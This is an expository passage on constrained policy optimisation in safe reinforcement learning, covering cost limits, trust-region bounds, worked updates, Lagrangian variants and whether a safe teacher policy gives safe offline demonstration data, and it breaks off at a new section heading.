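# Constrained policy optimisation as a source of safe demonstration data: what a safe teacher policy can and cannot provide

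## What are a cost limit, a teacher policy and an offline dataset?

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is an algorithm that trains a controller, such as the software that drives a robot, to do a task well while keeping a chosen measure of harm near a set limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. CPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

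Researchers record the behaviour of controllers trained with CPO and related algorithms, then use the recordings to train other controllers. The recorded controller is called the teacher, and the one that learns from the recordings is the student. This approach is attractive where trial and error is dangerous, because the student can learn without trying anything out. However, the label "made by a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm" is a poor guide to whether the student will be safe. The existing collections of recordings come from several algorithms, including CPO, and many of the collections deliberately include unsafe behaviour.

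### A robot, its policy and its reward

One example can illustrate the whole subject. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, presented Safety Gym, a set of simulated test tasks. In one task, a small robot moves on a flat plane, using one motor to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal, which moves somewhere new each time the robot arrives. Circular hazards lie on the ground between the robot and its goals, but they are not solid, so the robot can drive straight through them. The simulator shuffles the layout before every attempt, so the robot cannot simply memorise a route.

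At each time step the robot is in some *state* $s$, which consists of its position, speed and surroundings as measured by its sensors. It then takes an *action* $a$. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, and in practice a neural network computes it. An *episode* is one complete attempt, here 1,000 steps long. After every step the simulator returns a *reward* $r$, a number that is higher when the robot gets closer to the goal and higher still when it arrives.

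Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward. In the theory that total usually carries a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number just below 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over the episodes that could occur when the robot follows $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The Stanford course notes *0. RL Basics* give the effective horizon as roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 here.

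Two more quantities come up constantly. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward the robot can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. The related quantity $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Their difference is the *advantage*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better or worse one action is than the policy's usual conduct in that state. Suppose the robot usually steers around hazards and now faces one with the goal directly behind it. Driving straight ahead has a positive advantage, because the robot gets to the goal sooner.

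### The cost and its limit

Nothing so far discourages the robot from taking the short way through. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is the standard way to add what is missing. It is a decision problem of the kind just described, plus one or more *cost* functions, each with a *cost limit* $d$. A cost is a number, separate from the reward, that the environment charges when the agent does something unsafe. Achiam and colleagues define the expected cost of a policy just as they define its expected reward:

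$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

The policies that keep within the limit form the feasible set $\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_C(\pi) \le d\}$, and the task is to find the best policy in that set:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J(\pi)$$

Costs have value functions and advantages too. For the robot in front of the hazard, driving straight on has both a positive reward advantage and a positive cost advantage, and CPO has to resolve this conflict between reward and cost at every update.

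In the example the cost is 1 for each step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 for every other step. The cost limit is 25 per episode, so on average the robot may spend at most 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards. Ray and colleagues used 25 in all their experiments with constraints, but they leave the choice of limit to whoever designs the system. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, uses the same limit and reports *normalised cost*, the measured cost divided by the limit, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit. On the robot's task, a policy trained with a standard algorithm to maximise reward alone had a normalised cost of 1.93, or about 48 steps in hazards per episode.

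The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so a policy can exceed it in some episodes and still be a correct solution to the CMDP. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with the same limit of 25. A policy runs 100 episodes, incurring no cost in 90 of them and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. The mean cost is 10, which is within the limit, but each of those 10 is an *over-limit episode*, with a cost four times the limit.

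*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. CPO constrains the expected total cost, which is among the most popular formulations and one of the more permissive. A stricter formulation requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode with probability 1, and another applies such a requirement to every step.

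Adding costs up also loses information about how they arose. A policy that clips the edge of a hazard for one step on 25 separate occasions incurs the same total cost as one that sits in the middle of a hazard for 25 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that this equates rare severe events with frequent mild ones, and they propose a measure based on runs of consecutive unsafe steps. The distinction matters for a robot that can run somebody over, though it may not matter much for one that only brushes past things.

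### Why not put a penalty in the reward?

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every step in a hazard and train as usual, but it is hard to choose the size of the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the test tasks, explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it. Algorithms that adjust the penalty gradually like this are called *Lagrangian methods*. CPO instead recalculates the trade-off at each update.

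Achiam and colleagues tested how much the size of a fixed penalty matters. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a safe area smaller than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred a very high cost. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn reward. The usable value lay between the two, and they knew of no way to find it beforehand.

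A weight that works for one task also doesn't carry over to the next. Tetteh and Fleming ran one of their algorithms with a hand-set weight on cost, and needed roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation tasks but 20 to 30 for running-speed tasks, where rewards are in the thousands rather than the tens. The cost limit was 25 for all of them. A limit is in units of what the designer wants to prevent, so the designer can at least argue about whether 25 is acceptable, which hardly anyone could do for a weight of 0.1.

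Ray and colleagues add that even a well-chosen penalty, which yields a careful policy by the end of training, places no requirement on the policies the robot tries before then.

Constraints may only move the problem from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that an error there can produce an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward can. They answer that people can teach a machine a cost function from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that a rule like "do not physically strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. Neither point changes the fact that a policy within its cost limit is safe only with respect to what the cost function counts.

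### Discounted cost and episode cost

The formula for $J_C$ above contains the discount factor. The limit of 25 steps per episode does not. These are two different quantities, and the literature moves between them without always saying so. The theory behind CPO concerns the *discounted cost*. Benchmarks such as Safety Gym report the *episode cost*, a plain sum over the steps:

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t} c_t$$

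where $\tau$ stands for one episode.

The gap between the episode cost and the discounted cost can be large. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the robot spends 25 steps in a hazard, the episode cost is 25. The discounted cost is about 22 if these are the first 25 steps of the episode, but about 0.001 if they are the last 25.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a rule for converting a limit on the share of unsafe steps into a discounted limit, assuming that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode. The discounted limit is the permitted share divided by $1-\gamma$. For the robot, the permitted share is 25 in 1,000, or 0.025, which gives a discounted limit of 2.5. The assumption is strong for a robot that meets hazards in clusters, so 2.5 is only a rough equivalent.

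A single experiment often uses both discounted and undiscounted totals. Tetteh and Fleming note that the programs they tested train their value functions on discounted totals but are evaluated on undiscounted ones. A theorem about discounted cost therefore does not directly bound the cost reported in a benchmark table. Below, the cost of an episode means the undiscounted sum unless a formula includes $\gamma$.

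### Teachers, students and recorded data

CPO is an *on-policy* algorithm. In each round, it collects new episodes by running the current policy, then uses them to improve that policy. The robot therefore has to keep driving throughout training, and it keeps entering hazards.

*Offline learning* does away with the driving. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Levine and colleagues define it as learning the best policy one can from a static dataset, with no further data collection. They distinguish it from *off-policy* learning, a wider term for methods that can use data from policies other than the current one but that often go on gathering more. An *offline dataset* for the robot is a long list of entries of the form

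$$(s,\, a,\, s',\, r,\, c)$$

which record the state, the action, the state that followed, the reward and the cost. One episode supplies 1,000 of them. Ordinary offline datasets lack the last item; Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a separate cost entry to theirs.

According to *Learning from the Test* (2026), the policy that produced the recorded behaviour may be anything from random exploration or hand-written rules to a previously trained agent. The *teacher* is the trained agent, a finished policy whose behaviour is recorded or, in some schemes, consulted while the student is learning. The *student* is the policy that learns from that behaviour. It usually has only the recordings, so it cannot query the teacher about states they don't include.

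The simplest way for it to learn is *behaviour cloning*, which treats the recordings as a set of questions and answers. The state is the question and the teacher's action is the answer. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, a common version picks the student policy $\pi_\theta$, with network parameters $\theta$, that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

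This formula includes neither reward nor cost, so it treats an action that took the robot into a hazard the same as one that steered it clear. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that cloning therefore needs a teacher worth copying, whereas other offline methods can use mediocre data because they also use the recorded rewards.

*Offline safe reinforcement learning* also uses the recorded costs. As in the CMDP, the aim is the highest reward within the cost limit, but the student has to learn from the dataset alone. Murphy describes the main handicap, which all offline methods share. The dataset does not show the consequences of actions that nobody took in a given state, and the student cannot try them.

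### Three different questions about safety

A claim that a policy of this kind is safe may refer to the teacher's training, the finished teacher or the student. Here $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ are the successive policies during the teacher's training, $\pi_T$ is the finished teacher and $\pi_S$ is the student.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts training as safe only if every policy the agent runs satisfies $J_C(\pi_k) \le d$. Ray and colleagues use a looser measure, the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. For the robot, a rate of 0.025 corresponds to the limit of 25 per episode. They concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

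**Is the finished teacher safe?** This depends only on whether $J_C(\pi_T) \le d$. A teacher can meet this condition even if costs were very high during training. Achiam and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods guarantee a policy within the limit only once training has converged. If training took place entirely in a simulator, any collisions along the way harmed nobody and may be irrelevant to someone building a dataset. Conversely, a run with an acceptable average cost can end with a policy that exceeds the limit.

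The student is safe if $J_C(\pi_S) \le d$, which a safe teacher does not guarantee. Small deviations from the teacher can take the student into states that the teacher seldom or never visited, whose costs are missing from the dataset. A safe teacher is not strictly necessary either, since a student that takes account of the recorded costs might learn from an unsafe teacher what to avoid.

Offline learning makes it especially easy to confuse the training question with the student question. Liu and colleagues recommend it because it avoids the dangers of exploration. It does avoid them, because a student that learns only from recordings cannot drive into anything while it learns. The student first incurs cost of its own when it starts controlling the robot.

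## How does constrained policy optimisation keep a policy near its cost limit during training?

Unlike its student, a teacher incurs cost from its first training episode. Achiam and colleagues therefore designed CPO to keep every policy in the sequence $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_K$ near the cost limit, not only the last one. The only sure way to find out a new policy's cost is to run it, but if the policy is unsafe, the robot will have driven through the hazards by then. CPO therefore has to predict the new policy's cost before running it, using episodes from the current policy.

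### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction starts from an exact identity, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. For a current policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the cost advantage under the old policy. The symbol $\rho^{\pi'}$ stands for the share of time that the new policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

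$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The change in cost is the average extra cost of the new policy's actions over the states the new policy visits. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts this per-step average into a total.

The recorded episodes come from the old policy $\pi$, so their actions and states are those of $\pi$, not the new policy $\pi'$. CPO can correct for the actions by weighting each one by $\pi'(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. There is no correction this simple for the states, so CPO uses the old state distribution $\rho^{\pi}$ in place of $\rho^{\pi'}$. The result is a *surrogate*, an estimate of the true change in cost.

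The surrogate is accurate for very small changes in the policy, but for larger ones it can leave out the cost of a new danger entirely. Suppose the new policy takes corners slightly wider, and this brings the robot into a cluster of hazards that the old policy never approached. The surrogate averages over the old policy's states, none of which lies in the cluster, so its estimate doesn't include the cost of driving there.

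Achiam and colleagues worked out how large this error can be. It depends partly on how far the two policies' states can differ, and they proved that

$$\lVert \rho^{\pi'} - \rho^{\pi} \rVert_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\right]$$

The left side adds up the differences between the two state distributions. On the right, $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. If the old policy turns left or right with equal probability, and the new one turns left 60% of the time and right 40%, the distance is 0.1.

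The error also depends on how much the new actions can cost in any one state. The largest such value is

$$\varepsilon = \max_s \left| \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right] \right|$$

Putting the two together gives the bound on which CPO's safety argument rests:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a) + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\right]$$

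The first term in the brackets gives the surrogate. The second allows for the states that the surrogate gets wrong, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. A corresponding lower bound limits how much reward an update can lose.

### The trust region

Achiam and colleagues describe an update based directly on this inequality, which accepts only policies for which the sum of the surrogate and the allowance stays within the limit. If the first policy is within the limit, so is every later one, and the reward never falls. The update always has a solution, since the policy can stay as it is. But with a discount factor close to 1, the allowance is so large that the policy would hardly move, so they don't use this update.

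CPO leaves the allowance out of the cost constraint and instead restricts how far the policy can move in one update. At round $k$ it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d$$

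$$\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi_k}}\left[D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)[s]\right] \le \delta$$

The first line is the surrogate for reward. The second requires the predicted cost to stay within the cost limit $d$. The third defines the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be worth relying on. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

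$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)[s] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)}$$

which is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The step size $\delta$ caps its average over the old policy's states. Without the second line, the problem is the one that trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) solves, an earlier algorithm with no notion of cost.

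Since the allowance is no longer part of the constraint, the next policy can exceed the limit. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts the cap on KL divergence into a cap of $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ on the average total variation distance. With $\delta = 0.01$ that is about 0.07, so the new policy may reassign around 7% of its action probability in an average state. Substituting the cap into the earlier bound gives

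$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The cost limit $d$ appears because the update keeps the surrogate cost at or below it. The fraction is the most by which the true cost can exceed $d$ after one exact update.

### How much the bound guarantees

Suppose each step costs at most 1, as it does for the robot among the hazards, and take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The slack is then

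$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140$$

But the total discounted cost can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, even if the robot is in a hazard at every step, so with these values the theorem rules out nothing. Reducing the slack to 1 with the same $\varepsilon$ would require a step size of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, about 20,000 times smaller, and training would become extremely slow.

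This calculation is slightly misleading because it treats $\varepsilon$ as a constant. In fact, $\varepsilon$ shrinks along with the step, since a policy has no average advantage over itself. But the theorem's guarantee was also weak under the settings of the 2017 experiments. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so $\varepsilon$ would have to fall below about 0.002 to bring the slack down to 10, the highest cost limit they set.

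Most of the slack comes from $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator. One factor of $1-\gamma$ is there because cost adds up over a long horizon, and the other because a slightly different action now can lead to different states for a long time afterwards. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, point out that TRPO and its relatives perform best when $\gamma$ is close to 1, which is where bounds of this type stop being informative. They replace one factor with a quantity that depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. If the robot's position after a few hundred steps hardly depends on its starting point, an early deviation cannot keep affecting its states forever, and the bound on average reward per step stays finite. Their result is about reward, but the same argument works for cost with the sign reversed.

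*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) also proves that the older guarantee becomes trivial as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and derives a separate bound for long-run average reward. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents ACPO, a constrained algorithm for the average-reward setting with its own worst-case bounds on lost reward and excess cost.

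The theory behind CPO explains why small steps should help and what could go wrong with large ones. It does not guarantee that a policy trained with ordinary settings is within its cost limit, so that has to be checked by measurement.

### From the problem to an update

The surrogate problem is still too hard to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Because the trust region is small, CPO can replace each part of the problem with a simple local approximation. Let $\theta_k$ be the current network parameters and $x = \theta - \theta_k$ the step. The approximate problem is

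$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top H x \le \delta$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the reward surrogate, the direction in which predicted reward rises fastest, and $b$ is the gradient of the cost surrogate. The number $e = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is how far the current policy's cost exceeds the limit, and is negative when the cost is below it. The Fisher information matrix $H$ describes how strongly each parameter change alters the action probabilities. The method approximates reward and cost linearly, but the KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation because its value and slope are both zero at the current policy.

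Each round begins by running the current policy to collect data, 50,000 or 100,000 steps in the 2017 experiments. CPO estimates $g$, $b$, $H$ and $e$ from these episodes. It then solves the *dual* problem, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are one multiplier per constraint in place of thousands of network parameters. With a single cost there are two multipliers, $\lambda$ for the trust region and $\nu$ for the cost limit, and the step is

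$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda} H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$$

The multiplier $\nu$ sets the weight of predicted cost relative to reward in the update. At $\nu = 0.5$, a unit of predicted cost counts the same as half a unit of lost reward. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the length of the step.

Both have closed formulas. Write $q_{gg} = g^\top H^{-1} g$, $q_{gb} = g^\top H^{-1} b$ and $q_{bb} = b^\top H^{-1} b$. When the cost limit affects the step,

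$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q_{gg} - q_{gb}^2/q_{bb}}{2\delta - e^2/q_{bb}}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{q_{gb} + \lambda e}{q_{bb}}$$

and when it does not, $\nu = 0$ and $\lambda = \sqrt{q_{gg}/2\delta}$. (Achiam and colleagues print $\delta$ where these formulas have $2\delta$, because their appendix states the trust region without the factor of one half.)

Computing $H^{-1}g$ directly is impractical for large networks. The policy network for the humanoid robot in the 2017 experiments had about 9,000 parameters, so $H$ would have around 80 million entries. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ by repeatedly multiplying $H$ by a vector, without inverting $H$.

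The proposed step may break the constraints of the surrogate problem because it is computed from linear and quadratic approximations of them. A *backtracking line search* therefore tries the full step, checks the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. This check uses the same batch of episodes as the rest of the update. It can detect a poor linear approximation, but not a surrogate that is inaccurate for the new policy.

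Sometimes no step inside the trust region would bring the predicted cost back within the limit. CPO then ignores reward and takes a *recovery step*, which reduces predicted cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

A line search follows this step too.

Given all these approximations, Achiam and colleagues added a margin of safety, which they call *cost shaping*. They constrain a larger cost,

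$$C^+(s,a,s') = C(s,a,s') + \Delta(s,a,s')$$

where $\Delta$ is never negative. In their experiments a small neural network supplied $\Delta$ by predicting the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, 20 steps for the more complex robots. The robot therefore begins to incur cost as it approaches danger. This also smooths the signal, which helps when unsafe states are rare and the raw cost is nearly always zero.

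The cost advantage estimates also needed tuning. For the more complex robots, a setting that relied on recorded costs far into the future made the estimated cost gradient much too large, which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues fixed this by giving less weight to distant costs.

### One update worked through

A two-parameter policy is enough to show how the update behaves. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.02$, so that the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2. Let $g = (1, 0)$ and $b = (1, 1)$. Raising the first parameter increases reward and cost equally, while raising the second increases only cost.

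With no cost limit, the best step is $(0.2, 0)$, straight along the reward gradient to the edge of the circle. This raises predicted cost by 0.2. If the current cost is 0.1 below the limit, that step would exceed the limit by 0.1. The formulas then give $\lambda \approx 3.78$ and $\nu \approx 0.31$, and the step becomes about $(0.182, -0.082)$. The policy still moves to the edge of the circle, but it lowers the second parameter to offset part of the cost added by raising the first. This gives up only 9% of the predicted reward gain and halves the predicted rise in cost.

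If the cost is 0.4 above the limit, the problem has no solution, because the largest reduction available inside the circle is about 0.283. CPO therefore takes the recovery step, about $(-0.141, -0.141)$, which leaves the predicted cost 0.117 above the limit. An ordinary update can then bring the cost down to the limit. The table shows how the update changes with the starting point, assuming the gradients stay the same.

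| Current cost | Multiplier $\nu$ | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the limit | 0 | (0.200, 0) | +0.200 | 0.1 below |
| 0.1 below | 0.31 | (0.182, −0.082) | +0.182 | at the limit |
| At the limit | 0.50 | (0.141, −0.141) | +0.141 | at the limit |
| 0.117 above | 0.73 | (0.070, −0.187) | +0.070 | at the limit |
| 0.4 above | none (recovery) | (−0.141, −0.141) | −0.141 | 0.117 above |

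While the cost limit is too far away to reach in a single step, the multiplier is zero and CPO behaves exactly like TRPO, maximising reward alone. Once a single step can reach the limit, every ordinary update is chosen so that its predicted cost is exactly at the limit, because in this example allowing more cost allows more reward, and the objective has no term that favours a lower cost.

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives two reasons why CPO tends to oscillate around the limit in practice, often with large overshoots. One is this late response, and the other is noise in the estimated cost advantages. Together they can push the policy over the limit. For example, if the true cost is 0.1 below the limit but an unlucky batch of episodes gives an estimate 0.3 below, CPO takes the full reward step and the true cost ends up 0.1 above. Milosevic and colleagues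 note that CPO's guarantee holds in the limit of infinite samples.

### Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods use a multiplier for the cost limit too, but they learn it gradually. They turn the constrained problem into a contest between two sets of variables,

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\nu \ge 0}\; J(\pi_\theta) - \nu\left(J_C(\pi_\theta) - d\right)$$

in which the policy parameters $\theta$ move to increase the expression while the multiplier $\nu$ moves to decrease it. After each round the multiplier changes according to

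$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \nu_k + \alpha\left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate.

The multiplier carries over from one update to the next, so it can be badly out of date. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the rate that Achiam and colleagues used for their comparison, the multiplier rises by 0.1 per round when the cost is 10 above the limit. If the policy changes only once the multiplier reaches 1, that takes ten rounds, and the robot breaks the limit in all of them. The opposite problem follows, because the multiplier is at its peak when the cost returns to the limit and starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit. CPO calculates a fresh multiplier at every update, so in the worked example $\nu$ can jump from 0 to 0.5 in a single round.

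*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this behaviour using control engineering. The usual rule for updating the multiplier adds up past violations, which makes it an *integral controller*, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates around its target. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The paper also notes that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies can exceed the limit before training converges.

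To fix this, they add two terms to the rule. A proportional term responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing, so the penalty can rise before the cost reaches the limit. This damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations, while the code stayed almost as simple as before.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses the same weakness with a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary rule and the rule of Stooke and colleagues are special cases of this controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier, and finds that it gets worse when a neural network supplies a different multiplier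 for each state.

CPO responds more quickly but is more complex. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as more mathematically structured than a common Lagrangian method but harder to implement. It also warns against treating Lagrangian training as a hard safety filter, which blocks unsafe actions as they arise. The same applies to CPO, because it limits average cost rather than blocking individual actions.

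### Variants of CPO

PCPO, the algorithm introduced in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), first takes a full reward step as if there were no cost. If the result breaks the limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint. In the worked example with the cost 0.1 below the limit, it steps to $(0.2, 0)$ and then back to $(0.15, -0.05)$. This update is also predicted to land exactly at the limit, but with a smaller reward gain than CPO's 0.182.

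PCPO needs no separate recovery step. With the cost 0.4 above the limit, one update would move the policy to $(-0.1, -0.3)$, where the predicted cost equals the limit. But that point is 0.316 from the start, well outside the radius of 0.2 within which the estimates are supposed to be reliable. Yang and colleagues prove a correspondingly looser worst-case bound for policies that start above the limit, and it grows with the size of the violation. For policies that start within the limit, the bound is the same as CPO's.

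On four simulated tasks, PCPO reportedly produced 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, conclude from the same results that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO.

Their own algorithm, FOCOPS, tries to avoid some of CPO's approximations. Zhang and colleagues list three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. FOCOPS removes the last two by first solving the surrogate problem over all possible policies, not just those that the network can represent. The answer has a simple form:

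$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Actions become more likely if they bring reward and less likely if they bring cost. FOCOPS then trains the network to match $\pi^*$ by ordinary gradient descent. In practice, it keeps $\lambda$ fixed and adjusts $\nu$ from its previous value with a rule like the Lagrangian one, whereas CPO computes a new multiplier at each update. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO in all six tasks where simulated robots had to walk or swim under a speed limit. Its average cost was slightly above the limit in two tasks, while CPO's was below it in all six.

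Milosevic and colleagues changed the trust region in their algorithm, C-TRPO, by using a measure of distance between policies that grows without bound as the new policy approaches the cost limit. In principle, the trust region then contains only policies within the limit. The cost limit influences every update, not just those near the boundary. C-TRPO still has to estimate costs from samples, and it keeps a recovery step for when those estimates fail.

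Chow, Nachum and colleagues show in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* that CPO without its line search is a special case of their method. The method replaces the limit on total cost with conditions on individual states, chosen so that a policy meeting all of them also keeps its total cost within the limit. The special case uses an average over states instead of these separate conditions.

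### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks with three robots (a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid). In the Circle task, also used in the fixed-penalty test described earlier, a robot runs around a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the point mass, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip is 5 wide, so most of the circle lies outside the strip. In the Gather task, a robot earns a reward of 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb.

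| Task | Episode length (steps) | Cost limit | Cost shown in the main plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, Circle | 50–65 | 5 | shaped |
| Ant, Circle | 500 | 10 | shaped |
| Humanoid, Circle | 1,000 | 10 | shaped |
| Point mass, Gather | 15 | 0.1 | true |
| Ant, Gather | 500 | 0.2 | shaped |

They trained CPO five times on each point-mass task and ten times on each of the other tasks. For comparison, they ran TRPO, which ignores cost, and a Lagrangian method they called primal-dual optimisation. The Lagrangian method used the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the two differed mainly in how they set the multiplier.

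TRPO exceeded the limit in every task, which confirmed that the limits mattered. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, nearly exactly for the point mass and approximately for the other robots. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit, but its cost often swung too far above or below it on the way because the multiplier adjusted too slowly. In the Circle task, for example, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until about round 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

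When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier high, at 1,000, for the point mass, the robot kept within the limit but earned much less reward in some cases.

The plots show the shaped cost in four of the five tasks. Because $\Delta$ is never negative, the true cost in those tasks was at or below the plotted value, so the plots understate how well CPO complied. These results also come from CPO with cost shaping, an added safeguard. Achiam and colleagues tested the effect of shaping by measuring the ant's true cost with and without it. Shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, and without it CPO still came close to satisfying the constraint.

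The comparison with Lagrangian methods has held up less well. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) reprints the experiments but notes that "the story is complicated", because later tests in Safety Gym, without cost shaping, reversed the ranking of constrained policy optimisation and Lagrangian methods.

The same thesis labels its cost plots "closer to the limit is better". That makes sense for an algorithm meant to earn as much reward as the limit permits, but it matters to anyone who plans to record the resulting policy. In the point mass's Gather task, the limit is 0.1 and each bomb costs 1. A policy whose average cost is exactly at the limit hits a bomb in up to about one episode in ten, and each of those episodes costs roughly ten times the limit.

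## How safe is the teacher it produces?

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on 18 Safety Gym tasks without the cost shaping that Achiam and colleagues had used. CPO exceeded its cost limit on nearly all of them.

### CPO against Lagrangian methods

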